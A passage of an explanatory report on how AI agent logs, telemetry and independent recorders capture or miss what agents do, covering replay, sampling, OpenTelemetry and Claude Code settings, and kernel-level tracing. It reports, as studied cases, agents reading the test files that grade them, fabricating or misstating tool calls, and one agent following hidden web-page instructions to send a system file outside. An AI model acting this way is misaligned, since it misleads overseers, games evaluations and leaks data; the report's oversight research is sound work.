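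Mock replay runs a model again and gives it the stored tool results in place of real ones. This lets a company try a new model or prompt on an old case without touching its live systems. But if the model makes a call that the original session did not contain, the log has no result to return. In the date-test example, a rerun might begin by listing the installed packages. Khatchadourian points out that the experimenter needs an explicit rule for such calls. The replay could stop, return an error or invent a plausible answer, but after any of these it no longer tests the original situation.

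Live replay runs the task again on real systems as they are now. It works well for checking whether a fault is gone, but poorly for learning what happened the first time. The missing package is now installed on the developer's machine, so a second agent would never encounter the error that affected the course of the first session.

Chawla and Koul propose a useful variation that keeps the model's recorded replies but runs new tool code. In one of their invented incidents, a trading tool mistakes a dollar amount for a number of shares and sells about $190,000 of stock instead of the requested $1,000 or so. The developers add a limit to the tool and replay the recorded call, which the tool now blocks. This is good evidence that the fix would have stopped this sale, but weak evidence about other sales. When they made 192 small alterations to their repaired tools, Chawla and Koul calculated that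 no test built from the recordings could detect 110 of them, because the altered code behaved the same on the one input each recording contained.

### Why reruns differ at temperature zero

Rerunning the same model with the same context and a temperature of zero often produces a different reply, although in theory it should produce the same one. This is mostly because computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions affects the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum post, gives an extreme case in which adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ yields 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 yields 0.1.

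A busy server processes many users' requests in one batch to save time. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the chips divide up their additions differently depending on the size of the batch. The same request can therefore produce slightly different token scores when more or fewer people are using the service. Researchers at the company Thinking Machines, whom Willison (2025) quotes, consider this the primary reason that hosted models' outputs vary. The differences are usually too small to matter, but if two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different token and produces different text.

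In the same researchers' experiment, which Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero gave 80 different outputs. Special code can remove the effect on fixed hardware and software, but the problem remains. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still starts from the fact that a prompt may get one answer when run alone and another when run in a batch.

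Agents make this worse because each reply affects what they do next. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on a set of programming tasks. For one model at its usual temperature, half of all pairs of runs had diverged by the fifth token. Setting the temperature to zero only delayed that point to the 56th token. The two Django runs described above were at temperature zero.

The final answer may not show most of this variation. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 invented financial cases, three times per case with each model, using the providers' default sampling. On average, 94–95% of runs gave the most common decision for their case, but only 45–52% matched the most common full sequence of tool calls, including inputs and results. The lowest possible figure with three runs is 33%. An auditor who reruns a case and gets the same decision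 has therefore learned little about the steps the original agent took.

A rerun that differs from the original log doesn't make the log wrong, since a rerun is a new session. A better test than letting the model run freely is to feed it the recorded tokens and check, at each position, whether it would have picked the next one. Karvonen and colleagues did this with a shared random seed and found that over 98% of tokens matched. If each token had an independent 98% chance of matching, a free-running copy would stay identical for 100 tokens only about 13% of the time ($0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$). So a log can closely constrain the model's behaviour even though reruns rarely reproduce it.

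The claim about distributions needs one small correction. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats nondeterminism as a shift in the probabilities themselves, so even a perfect log determines them only to within rounding error.

Replay is a much weaker test of whether a log is complete. Khatchadourian took the records of 48 runs in which repeated runs agreed perfectly, and deleted the first tool call from every record. The records still agreed perfectly and passed a format check. The same happened when he deleted all the calls. A scaffold that always loses the same kind of event will produce logs that look very consistent.

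### The same call for different reasons

Vispute and Kadam argue that even a log with all the generated text has a further limit. At each step, a typical system stores the message history, the scaffold's own variables, and the tool calls with their results. They propose that nobody can, in general, faithfully reconstruct the agent's "reasoning provenance" from this stored state in a form that allows comparison across sessions. By this term they mean why the agent chose an action, what it concluded from the result, how that changed its strategy, and which version of its plan it was following.

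Their example is an agent investigating failed connections to a database. In run A, it checks the listener, the program that accepts incoming connections, because it is working through the system's layers from the top down. In run B, it makes the same check because it noticed the letters "TNS" in an error message. The calls and results are identical, so a reader can't tell from them why the agent checked the listener. The agent's text may help, but it may omit the reason or give one made up afterwards. Its wording will also vary from run to run, which makes it hard to count reasons across a thousand sessions.

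The argument is weaker if the log is complete. Suppose that runs A and B came from the same model and had identical tokens up to and including the call. Then their activations were also identical, apart from rounding, so there was no hidden difference between them. If the agent had a top-down plan in only one run, the tokens must differ somewhere, perhaps in a sentence of reasoning several steps earlier. The example shows that a log of only calls and results can omit the reason for a call, but for a full transcript it shows only that the reason may be hard to find or classify.

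Someone with the exact context and the weights could also test what influenced the call by deleting "TNS" from the error message and computing the probability of the same call again. If it fell from, say, 90% to 20%, the error message evidently mattered. If it stayed at 90%, the result would be harder to interpret, because the plan and the error message might each have been enough alone. In that case there may be no single real reason for the call, just as there may not be for a person who had two good reasons to do something.

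Vispute and Kadam's argument is about stable fields that software can compare, and it is convincing as a practical point. A company that wants to know how often its agent changes plans after the first step would find it very hard to get a reliable count from free text. Vispute and Kadam do not claim that recovering the reasons is logically impossible.

Vispute and Kadam's remedy is to make the agent fill in fields for its intent, observation and inference at every step. Like the required "reason" field described earlier, these would hold the agent's own statements. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that the agent might rationalise, write plausible but empty entries, or follow stylistic habits that differ between model families. They had not yet tested how well the fields work.

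### Practice and principle

Most of the gaps come from current logging practice. Exact contexts, settings and reasoning text all pass through somebody's software, which could store them. Customers have a harder time establishing the exact model version, because they have to trust the provider or run checks like those of Karvonen and colleagues. If the weights are available, the computation inside the model doesn't need a separate record, although people still have to interpret it. With enough effort, a developer could keep a log that almost completely specified what the model did.

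Even a perfect transcript cannot establish the premises about the outside world, because it contains only what passed between the user, the model and the scaffold.

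## What recording tools keep and discard by design

Most people who run agents rely on what their tools record by default, although a determined developer could keep a nearly complete log. Much of this recording software follows OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for data about running programs, so that one company's product can send records to another company's database. Its conventions for generative AI are a good guide to what engineers think is worth recording. These conventions and the manuals of particular tools describe intended behaviour. Actual logs can be worse, and the manuals mention several past bugs.

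### What the conventions ask for

An April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives every field a requirement level. For a call to a model, the only fields it always requires are the operation type and the provider's name. It also requires an error type if the call failed and the model's name if it is available. It recommends token counts, the temperature and the name of the model that replied. The system prompt, messages and tool definitions are "opt-in", so software should leave them out unless somebody asks for them.

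The conventions recommend even fewer fields for a tool call. They recommend recording the tool's name but make its arguments and result opt-in, so a span that complies with them could show little more than that a tool called "Bash" ran for eight seconds. The result field is also defined only for successful calls. If a tool fails, the error text returned to the agent may appear only in the input messages of the next model call, which are opt-in too.

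Prompts and outputs are large and often contain private information, so OpenTelemetry's default is "Don't record instructions, inputs, or outputs". A hospital that logged every prompt would soon have a second, less protected copy of its patient records. For production systems where volume or privacy is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere, with its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the span.

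The conventions are also unfinished. According to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, the project moved them to a separate repository in June, and they still had no official release by 21 August. Older software should keep using its existing version, so two products can both follow the conventions but use different names for the same field. For instance, the provider's name moved from "gen_ai.system" to "gen_ai.provider.name", so a search for only the new name would miss the older records.

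### One tool call from event to stored row

In the earlier example of the failing date test, the agent ran a command to install a missing package, and the installer printed a long output. Suppose the agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the developer's company collects the agent's telemetry, the data it sends to a central server about its own activity. Anthropic documents this telemetry in unusual detail, so we can follow the command to the database.

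The first stage is instrumentation, the code that detects an event and records it. Before a command runs, Claude Code checks whether it has permission and logs the decision. A company can attach its own script to this check, and the script may rewrite the command, so the command that runs can differ from the one the model generated. The log also records the source of each decision, but it uses the single value "config" for project settings, personal rules, the permission mode and approvals from earlier in the session. Since version 2.1.216, "config" has also covered cases where the permission prompt itself failed, which earlier versions logged as rejections by the user. An auditor counting rejections could therefore see a drop after the upgrade even if developers' behavior hadn't changed.

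When the installer finishes, Claude Code logs a "tool result" event. This event contains the tool's name, whether the call succeeded, how long it took, and the sizes of the input and the result, but not the output itself. Claude Code saves the output in a separate record only if the company has turned on both tracing and a setting for tool content. A call that raises an error leaves no output record, although another setting can add the error message to the result event. Claude Code also doesn't record an output when the agent rereads an unchanged file or opens an image. If a web search moves to the background while it runs, its eventual result isn't recorded either.

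Claude Code logs a "user prompt" event even for turns it starts on its own. In sessions a developer starts, it also attributes the agent's commands and edits to the developer's account, because the agent has no account of its own. If the agent installed a package, a security team searching for who installed it would find the developer's email address.

Instrumentation also covers only the program that contains it. Developers can build applications around Claude Code with a software kit that runs the command-line program in the background. According to Anthropic, the command-line program records the telemetry and the kit produces none of its own. If the surrounding application decides when to start the agent, or discards its answer, the telemetry won't include that decision unless the developers record it themselves.

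The recording tool then serialises the record, converting it into a form that can be sent over a network and stored in a database. Claude Code used to put the text of a prompt in a field called "prompt" and the prompt's identifier in "prompt.id". Some databases interpret the dot as nesting, so they treated "prompt" as a container for "id" and could lose the text. To avoid this, version 2.1.287 sends a second copy of the text under another name. A careful reader of the older rows could have noticed the loss, because a separate field gives the prompt's length.

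The event can include the call's arguments if the company asks for them, but Claude Code cuts each value at 512 characters and the whole set at about 4,000. A short install command fits within these limits, but if the agent created a new file of 3,000 characters, the event would omit about five-sixths of it. Output records have a much higher default limit of 60 KB, and when Claude Code cuts one, it adds a marker and the original length.

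Whether the log matches what the model received depends on where the output is shortened. In the date-test example, the scaffold shortened the installer's output before returning it to the model, so the log matches what the model received, although both lack the line about the second package. If a tool shortens only the stored copy, the log lacks something the model received, and a reader could wonder why the agent responded to an error that appears nowhere in the log.

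By default, Claude Code's telemetry redacts prompts and replies, replacing them with a placeholder, and leaves out arguments and outputs. Defaults can differ even between products from the same company. Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes how Cowork, another of the company's agents, exports prompts, requests, tool usage and errors, and Niemi notes that Cowork includes the full details automatically. OpenTelemetry also lets a company attach code that changes messages before storage, and the log should then contain the changed version. A reader would have to know about that code to realise that the model had received something else.

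The table shows how much the settings matter for the installation. The figures are invented, but the fields are those in Anthropic's documentation.

| | Telemetry on, content settings off | Tracing and content settings on |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Bash | Bash |
| Outcome | Success | Success |
| Time taken | 8.2 seconds | 8.2 seconds |
| Command | Size only: 64 bytes | Full text |
| Output | Size only: 21,000 bytes | Full text, as returned to the agent |

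### Lost batches, deleted files and what readers see

Engineers usually send spans to the server in batches, because sending each one separately would slow the agent down. A team writing for CNCF, a foundation for open-source cloud software, recommends this and accepts that if the server is unreachable, "you lose telemetry — not availability". That priority is sensible for a company whose customers are waiting, but spans still in memory when a program crashes may never be sent, and they describe the moments before the crash. A lost span can also leave the spans below it without a parent, so a reader can see a tool call but not the task it belonged to.

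Anthropic reports that from version 2.1.191 until version 2.1.212, Claude Code sent its telemetry in a form that Azure Monitor and some other servers rejected. A company that relied on one of those servers could have had an empty database for weeks when the agent was busy. Settings in the project the agent is working on can also switch off part of the telemetry, unless an administrator or the developer has fixed the setting elsewhere. An auditor who finds no records therefore has to check whether the agent was idle, the server refused the data, or a project file turned the export off.

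Claude Code also keeps a transcript on the developer's machine, and this is usually much fuller than the telemetry. According to Anthropic, the file records in plain text anything that passes through a tool, including file contents and command output. It may also contain the system prompt and tool definitions. A company with only timings in its central database might therefore find the full text of a session on a developer's laptop.

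An investigation that starts six weeks after an incident may have only metadata left to examine. Claude Code deletes most transcripts after 30 days by default, and developers can choose not to write them at all. The programmer Simon Willison calls the deletion a "nasty default" and explains how to postpone it for 274 years (Willison, 2025). On the provider's side, Anthropic keeps commercial customers' data for 30 days as standard and offers some organisations the option of having none kept.

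The local file is also protected only by the operating system's file permissions, so a program running under the developer's account, as the agent's own commands often do, could probably edit it. An agent normally has no reason to change its transcript and no tool for doing so, but a local copy is still weaker evidence than one already sent to a server the agent can't write to.

OpenTelemetry's May 2026 post *Inside the LLM Call* notes that many platforms display messages as raw JSON, a data format full of brackets and quotation marks. It recommends a viewer that turns them into something like a chat. This is much easier to read, but the reader then depends on the viewer to display every field that matters. When there are hundreds of sessions a day, people won't read most of them. The team writing for CNCF uses software to flag sessions with loops, high costs or tool errors, and people review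 only those. This would probably miss a session that did the wrong thing quickly and at low cost.

### How sampling changes a failure rate

Some recording tools save money by keeping only a sample of runs, chosen either at the start of each run or at the end. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that should be available at the start for this purpose, such as the operation and the requested model, but none of them shows whether the run will fail. A tool can keep every failure only if it holds the data until the run is over.

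Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs and 50 of them fail. The recording tool keeps every failure and a random 10% of the successes, so it stores 50 failures and about 95 successes. About 34% of the stored runs failed, although the true failure rate is 5%. Anyone who read the database without knowing the sampling rule would think the agent failed about seven times as often as it does.

Weighting repairs this. Let $p_i$ be the chance that the tool keeps run *i*, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Each stored run gets the weight $w_i = 1/p_i$, which is the number of original runs it represents. The estimated failure rate is

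$$\hat{r} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i}{\sum_i w_i} = \frac{50 \times 1}{50 \times 1 + 95 \times 10} = 5\%$$

The number of stored successes will vary by chance, but it should fall between about 77 and 113 in 95% of such samples, which gives estimates between 4.2% and 6.1%. If the tool also counts all runs, dividing 50 by 1,000 gives the exact rate.

The method depends on knowing the rule that applied to each run. If the tool had kept 20% of successes, the database would contain about 190 of them, and an analyst who assumed 10% would get a failure rate of 2.6%. The easiest protection is to store the sampling chance with every run, since somebody may change the rule later.

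Weighting can't recover what happened in the 855 or so successful runs that the tool discarded. If the AI also deleted a file it should have left alone in four of the 950 successful runs, the chance that none of the four is in the sample is $0.9^4$, or about 66%. In that case the weighted estimate of such deletions is zero, and nobody reading the log has any reason to look for them.

What a recording tool keeps also depends on how it defines failure. The tool can easily detect an error code, but it will usually count a run that ends normally with a wrong answer as a success. If it kept a random tenth of successes, the database would contain about ten out of 100 such runs. Reviewers who found all ten could estimate the total quite well, but they couldn't identify the other 90 or warn the people who used those answers.

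Weighting also doesn't help with runs that never reached the sampler, because they had no chance of being kept and so no stored run can represent them. If 20 of the 50 failed runs crashed before sending any data, the estimated failure rate would be 30 divided by 980, or 3.1%.

### Missing reasoning text

Sampling removes whole runs, while the rules for reasoning text remove the same part of every run. A provider can return the full text, a summary, an encrypted block or nothing. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can keep all the reasoning text, because the model generates it there. A summary may be easier to read, but it lacks the exact words that the model's later tokens depended on. An encrypted block can preserve those words for the provider, but the customer's log contains only a string the customer cannot read.

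The scaffold may then remove more. Claude Code's event for the agent's replies leaves out reasoning text and tool calls. A separate setting saves the whole body of each request and response, but Anthropic states that Claude Code redacts extended thinking there too, so even the fullest telemetry contains no reasoning text.

A log may at least show how much is missing. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* field list includes the number of output tokens a model used for reasoning. If a reply used 2,000 output tokens and 1,800 were reasoning, a reader can tell that the log lacks most of what the model generated. Even with the reasoning text, it would take experiments to determine whether that text accurately describes the process behind the action.

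### Compaction, sub-agents and the order of events

When Claude Code replaces a long history with a summary, a step called compaction, the telemetry records whether this succeeded, how long it took, and roughly how many tokens there were before and after. A reader might learn that 160,000 tokens became 12,000, but not which of the user's instructions the summary kept. The local transcript is more useful for finding that out. *How Sessions Work*, an unofficial guide to Claude Code, describes a summary entry in the transcript that a reader can compare with the earlier messages.

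A main agent can start sub-agents to do parts of a task. In a trace, a sub-agent's model calls and tool calls appear below the tool call that started it. The ordinary event log also has an entry for each sub-agent that finishes, with its running time, number of tool calls and token total. That total covers only the sub-agent's final request, so adding up the totals greatly understates how much the sub-agents processed in long tasks.

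Parallel calls make the order of a log harder to interpret. Suppose an agent starts a test suite at 10:00:00 and a file search at 10:00:05. The search takes five seconds and the tests take thirty. Claude Code logs a tool result when the tool finishes, so the search result appears first. A reader could conclude that the agent ran the tests because of something it found in the search, when the tests were already running. Subtracting each call's duration from its finishing time gives roughly the order in which the calls started.

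Claude Code numbers its events, but the count returns to zero when the program restarts, so if a developer resumes a session the next day, a later event can have a lower number than an earlier one. Anthropic advises sorting by time and using the number only for events with the same timestamp. If agents run on machines whose clocks differ by two seconds, timestamps can't establish the order of events less than two seconds apart. The links between parent and child spans are safer evidence of order, because a sub-agent cannot start before the call that created it.

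Some events have no log entry of their own. When a request to the model fails, Claude Code retries up to ten times by default and logs an error event only after giving up. A request that fails three times and then succeeds therefore leaves no error event, although the optional traces include each retry.

### When the model changes under the same name

Developers often request a model by an alias, a general name that the provider can later point at a newer version. OpenTelemetry therefore has separate fields for the model requested and the model that replied. In its examples, the request is for "gpt-4" and the reply comes from "gpt-4-0613". If a log contains only the requested name, the provider could change the model between Monday and Tuesday and the two days' entries would look the same.

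The model can also change within a session. When a model refuses a request, the provider's server may retry it on another model, and the user never sees the refusal. Claude Code has an event that records this. Since version 2.1.212, it has also recorded whether more than one model served a sub-agent's requests and which model wrote the final response. Older logs may list only the model the sub-agent was supposed to use.

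Even the second field depends on the provider. OpenTelemetry warns that the provider name is based on the information available to the recording software and may be wrong, because many services accept requests in the same format and pass them on to other companies' models.

### TRACE, a tool built to record more

TRACE, the auditing framework in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, shows what designers can keep when research is the only purpose. It stores the full input to every model call, the changes to files in the workspace, and both the requested model and the one the provider reports. It uses a single fixed release of Pi, an open-source scaffold, so an upgrade can't change what the entries mean. Pi normally loads instruction files and extensions it finds on the machine, but TRACE turns this off and records whatever each session did load.

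TRACE covers memory especially thoroughly. Many agents store facts about a user and insert them into later conversations. TRACE records which memories the scaffold selected, how it turned them into text, where it inserted them and whether anything changed them. In an experiment with 3,000 runs, agents answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections using fixed search results. Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article with misinformation or a conspiracy claim in 54% of its answers when a memory described the user as distrustful of the mainstream media, and in 24% when there was no memory.

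The scaffold delivered this memory in a message that the user could not see. A log with only the user's question, the search results and the answer would omit the memory that influenced them. Two people could ask the same question and get different sources, and an auditor comparing their logs might attribute the difference to chance. If the logs included the full input, the auditor could find the extra sentence.

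This approach uses a lot of storage, because each model call repeats most of the previous input. If a session has *n* calls and each turn adds *k* tokens, a transcript that stores each message once needs about *kn* tokens. Storing every input in full needs

$$k + 2k + \dots + nk = \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

If an agent makes 100 calls and each turn adds 1,000 tokens, saving the full input to every call takes about 5 million tokens, while saving each turn once takes 100,000. Vispute and Kadam describe similar repetition in LangGraph, a popular framework that saves a snapshot of the agent's state at every step, each containing all the earlier messages. Software can avoid much of the repetition by storing only what changed, as long as it can rebuild each input exactly.

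TRACE does not try to reproduce commercial products, so its records are evidence about agents running in Pi. The election experiment was also simpler than most real work because compaction was turned off and its tools returned pages the experimenter had prepared, without using the internet. The prepared pages removed most of the uncertainty about the outside world.

### What better settings can recover

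Current logs usually give a reliable record of the order of steps in a single thread and how long each took. If a company turns on content recording and the limits are high enough, the log will also have the arguments of each call and the results as the tool returned them. Claude Code's traces separate the time a tool spent running from the time it spent waiting for permission, so a reader can tell whether a command was slow or was waiting for a developer to approve it.

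Token counts are also reliable once the reader knows how they are defined. Providers can cache text they have already processed, which makes repeated inputs cheaper. Claude Code leaves cached tokens out of its input count, while OpenTelemetry includes them. For a request with 2,000 new tokens, 50,000 read from the cache and 1,000 written to it, Claude Code would record an input of 2,000 and a tool that follows OpenTelemetry would record 53,000. Both figures are correct, but a chart that combined them would be misleading.

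The table separates gaps that a company can close from those that remain. Its examples come from Claude Code because that tool's documentation covers all of these cases.

| Feature | Telemetry with content settings off | Can a setting recover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Command and arguments | Size only | Yes. Long values may be cut in the events, but a setting can save complete requests to files |
| Tool results | Size only | Yes, mostly. Saved requests contain the results that went back to the model |
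| Summary after compaction | Token counts only | Yes, from saved requests or the local transcript |
| Failed attempts before a successful request | No separate entry | Yes, with tracing |
| Reasoning text | Absent | No, Claude Code redacts it even in saved requests |
| Changes that a tool made but did not report | Absent | No |
| What colleagues agreed before writing the prompt | Absent | No |

The settings affect only what is recorded after somebody turns them on. If a company discovers a problem in March and enables full recording in April, it will have only names, sizes and times for the March sessions, unless a local transcript has survived.

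Reasoning text is unrecoverable only for people who depend on this scaffold and its provider. Someone running an open-weight model with their own scaffold could store it. Changes that are never reported to the scaffold are a more basic problem, because a scaffold can store only what it receives.

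## Comparing agent logs with independent recorders

Finding changes that a tool never reported requires comparing the scaffold's log with the output of a second recorder. Several research groups have built such recorders. Most have demonstrated them on a few prepared cases, and only one has measured how often ordinary logs are wrong.

### Reconciling an agent's record with intercepted calls

Vispute and Kadam want agents to fill in fields for their intent, observations and inferences at every step, and to list their tool calls. Because an agent could list its calls incorrectly, Vispute and Kadam also add three components that record the calls separately.

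- The first sits in front of each tool server, a program that offers tools to the agent, and logs every request and response.
- The second logs each shell command just before it runs, with its arguments and the time.
- The third watches the agent's working directories and logs each file that appears, changes or disappears.

After the session, a program called the reconciler compares the agent's record with these three logs and writes a fidelity score between 0 and 1. One part of the score is coverage, the share of intercepted calls that also appear in the agent's record, calculated separately for tool servers and shell commands. Another is the match rate, the share of paired calls on which the two records agree. The score also accounts for fabricated calls, which appear only in the agent's record, and hidden calls, which appear only in the interceptors' logs.

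In an invented session, the interceptors log four tool-server requests and six shell commands. The agent's record lists nine calls. Eight of them correspond to the four requests and four of the six commands, though the two records give different inputs for one of these calls. The ninth, a run of the full test suite, does not appear in the interceptors' logs.

| Part of the score | Calculation | Value |
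|---|---|---|
| Tool-server coverage | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
| Shell coverage | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| Match rate | 7 of 8 | 0.88 |
| Fabrication rate | 1 of 9 | 0.11 |
| Hidden call rate | 2 of 10 | 0.20 |

Vispute and Kadam do not give a formula for combining the parts. A plain average, with the last two subtracted from 1, would be

$$\frac{1.00 + 0.67 + 0.88 + (1 - 0.11) + (1 - 0.20)}{5} \approx 0.85$$

This counts each hidden call twice, because a hidden call also lowers coverage. One could instead divide the seven calls on which both records fully agree by the 11 distinct calls that appear in either record, which gives 0.64. A fidelity score therefore means little without its components.

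A fabricated tool call can result from the design of the agent's scaffold rather than from deception. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, a 2026 paper on errors in tool use, attributes most of the fabrication in its experiments to scaffolds that accept an action and a final answer in the same reply, which lets the agent finish before the tool has run.

Vispute and Kadam give one real example, from an agent that diagnoses faults in cloud infrastructure. The agent reported searching the Montreal region, but its request was for Ashburn. An engineer with an outage in Montreal would have been reading about the wrong data centre. The reconciler compares inputs to find such errors, but the paper lists no separate rate for inputs among the score's parts. If the match rate covered only tool names, searching the wrong region would not lower the score.

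The example is also weak evidence against ordinary logs, because a transcript with the exact request would have exposed the mistake too. The agent's disclosure differed from what a good log would contain. Of the three components, the file watcher is the most likely to record something a transcript lacks.

The March 2026 paper describes a method and a plan for evaluating it but reports no measured fidelity scores. Vispute and Kadam intend to report the average score, the types of mismatch and whether longer investigations score worse.

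### How often scaffolds' own records are wrong

Later in the year, a different group, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), reported measurements in *Hearsay*. They kept a ledger outside the scaffold, with every model request and reply on one side and process starts and file changes on the other. They then compared the ledger with the scaffold's record to find omissions and additions in that record.

Dai and colleagues compared 365 records from five coding scaffolds with independent recordings. The scaffolds worked on 14 short tasks with models from three companies. The comparison found at least one difference in 227 records. Most differences were harmless. For example, a scaffold may store the output of the last command but never send it to the model, because the run is over. The researchers judged that 33 records, or 9%, would mislead a reader.

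Thirty-one of those 33 came from one scaffold, SWE-agent, which accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but its saved record contains neither the reply nor the rejection. With GPT-5.5, 37 of 412 tool calls were missing, across 19 of 28 runs. Of the missing calls, 21 were sent in a group, 14 had an argument that SWE-agent rejects, and two remain unexplained. The model received the rejections, so these transcripts lack part of both its input and its output.

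SWE-agent did not run the calls it rejected, so their absence does not hide any file changes. Their absence does matter to someone who wants to know what the agent tried to do or why it suddenly repeated itself.

The number of records with this fault depended on the model. By the same automatic count, 4 of SWE-agent's 28 records with Claude Sonnet 5 were misleading, as were 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 figure is an undercount, because 19 of its records lacked calls and the count missed four of them. A company that checked its logs carefully and then switched models could find that the check no longer applied.

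A second recorder also makes it possible to estimate *c*, the chance that the log contains an entry for an event that happened. For SWE-agent with GPT-5.5, *c* was 375 out of 412, or about 91%. At that rate, a reader who initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model requested a certain call should lower it to about 2.2% if the log has no entry for the call. But *c* varies between calls. It is zero for calls in refused replies and close to 100% for most others.

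Careful reading was a poor substitute for an independent recorder. Dai and colleagues asked two AI models whether records were faithful, including 14 that each lacked one of the agent's replies, and neither model could tell the incomplete records from the complete ones. One model called 7 of the 14 incomplete records unfaithful, along with 5 of 13 complete ones. The other called 8 of the 14 incomplete records unfaithful, along with 11 of 14 complete ones.

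To test the ledger itself, the researchers made one known change in each of 66 copies of records. The comparison, using rules fixed beforehand, found 64 of the changes and raised no false alarms on 84 unchanged records. That is good evidence that it works on short coding tasks. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework, though AI models made those judgements by reading the source code.

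### Recording in the kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system. A program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. A recorder in the kernel can log these calls whether they come from the agent or from a script the agent wrote. AgentSight and Agent-Warden both use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel after checking that they are safe.

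Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, combine kernel events with the text that passes between the agent and its model. Encryption hides this text on the network, so AgentSight copies it on the agent's machine while it is still readable. It then uses three clues to connect a model's reply with the events that follow:

- **Ancestry.** The process that caused the event descends from the agent's own process.
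- **Timing.** The event comes shortly after the reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Arguments.** A file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the system call.

If a reply contains a command to create report.txt and a descendant process of the agent opens that file 200 milliseconds later, all three clues (ancestry, timing and arguments) link the event to the reply. Zheng and colleagues write that the clues "definitively establish causal relationships", which seems too strong. When an agent starts two scripts at once, both have the same ancestor and fall in the same time window, so only the arguments can distinguish them. A command that runs for ten minutes will cause most of its events after the window has closed.

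AgentSight was tested in three demonstrations. In the first, an agent building a program followed hidden instructions on a web page and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37 that covered the whole sequence, and a second language model read them and flagged an attack. In the second, AgentSight detected an agent that kept repeating a search with the same wrong arguments. In the third, six agents worked on one project, and the record of 3,153 events showed that they delayed each other by locking files. The demonstrations show that the joined record can be useful, but they don't measure how often AgentSight links an event to the wrong reply.

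Recording slowed the agent by 2.9% on average, ranging from 0.4% for compiling code to 4.9% for writing it. These figures are rough because each condition was run only three times, and the 4.9% slowdown amounts to about one second. The paper contains little about limitations beyond the time and cost of the second model's analysis.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower problem of following an agent's influence through files. It marks the agent's process, and the mark then spreads by four rules.

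1. A marked process passes the mark to any process it starts.
2. A marked process passes it to any file it writes.
3. A marked file passes it to any process that reads it.
4. A marked process that ends passes it to its parent process.

In their notation, the marks form a row $\tau$ with an entry for every process and file, 1 if marked and 0 if not. An event adds marks as follows:

$$\tau^{(t+1)} = \tau^{(t)} \lor \left(\tau^{(t)} \otimes C^{(t)}\right)$$

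The matrix $C^{(t)}$ has a single 1, which links the source of the latest event to its destination. If a marked script writes to an unmarked file, the multiplication marks the file with a 1. The symbol $\lor$ means "or", so anything already marked stays marked.

In the test, an agent started a script that wrote a temporary file and renamed it. Later, a monitoring script that the agent had not started used another program to read the file. The third rule marked the reading program, and when that program ended, the fourth rule marked the monitoring script, so Agent-Warden could connect the monitoring script to the agent. Langfuse, a product that records what an application reports about itself, could not make this connection because nobody had set up the monitoring script to report to it.

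Agent-Warden reconstructed the full chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each of two versions of the software on each of two types of processor. Every run used the same prepared scenario, so the result is evidence of repeatability but provides little information about varied work. Average overhead was between 0.2% and 3.5%.

Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the rules can link too much. The fourth rule marks a parent process even if it never used anything its child produced. Suppose a nightly backup program reads one file that the agent wrote. The third rule marks the program, and the second then marks every file it writes afterward, including copies of documents the agent never touched. Marks also disappear when the machine restarts, because the system keeps them in memory. Agent-Warden doesn't record prompts or model replies.

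### Recorded purposes and recorded effects

In the failing date test, a kernel recorder could have logged the installer replacing the second package's files. Those entries might be hard to find, since installing a package can write hundreds of files, and they wouldn't show whether anyone wanted the replacement. The transcript doesn't record the replacement, but it contains the error message that explains why the agent ran the installer.

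*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026), a newer system, illustrates this trade-off. It ran agents in isolated virtual machines and recorded their system calls and network traffic. In one task, an agent had to find fabricated references in a bibliography. One action in its log looked up seven titles in Crossref, a database of publications. The system record showed 35 connections to Crossref for the same action. That count of connections is accurate, but treating it as a count of lookups would overstate them by a factor of five.

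Two assessors then studied the system records for 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed their tests. In 16 of these combinations, they found activity they considered unrelated to the task. In six of the 16, all with the same model, the agent had read the test files used to grade it, which is hard to explain innocently. The passing test results did not show this.

In other cases, whether an action counts as unrelated depends on its purpose. One of the examples of unrelated activity is a DuckDuckGo search during the bibliography task. According to the agent's log, it tried a web search as a fallback after Crossref returned only approximate matches. Given that explanation, the search looks like a reasonable attempt at the task, even if nobody asked for it. Bühler and colleagues went back to the agent's log whenever the agent's intent was unclear.

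The same paper found no significant slowdown from recording. With ten runs per condition, though, the test could detect only large effects.

Application logs do not reliably record an agent's purposes. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, a 2026 study of how coding agents use documents, originally planned to classify why agents read each file, but dropped the category because a logged file read is compatible with many intentions.

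In *EPISTEME* (2026), coding agents had to label every call with a type, such as collecting information or testing a hypothesis. They declared 96.3% of 3,714 shell calls to be read-only. A kernel recorder could partly check these declarations by showing which commands wrote to a file. Some mismatches between the declarations and the recording would be trivial, because test programs often write temporary files. Kernel events could not show whether an agent had a hypothesis when it declared that it was testing one.

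### Whether the independent recorder supplies the truth

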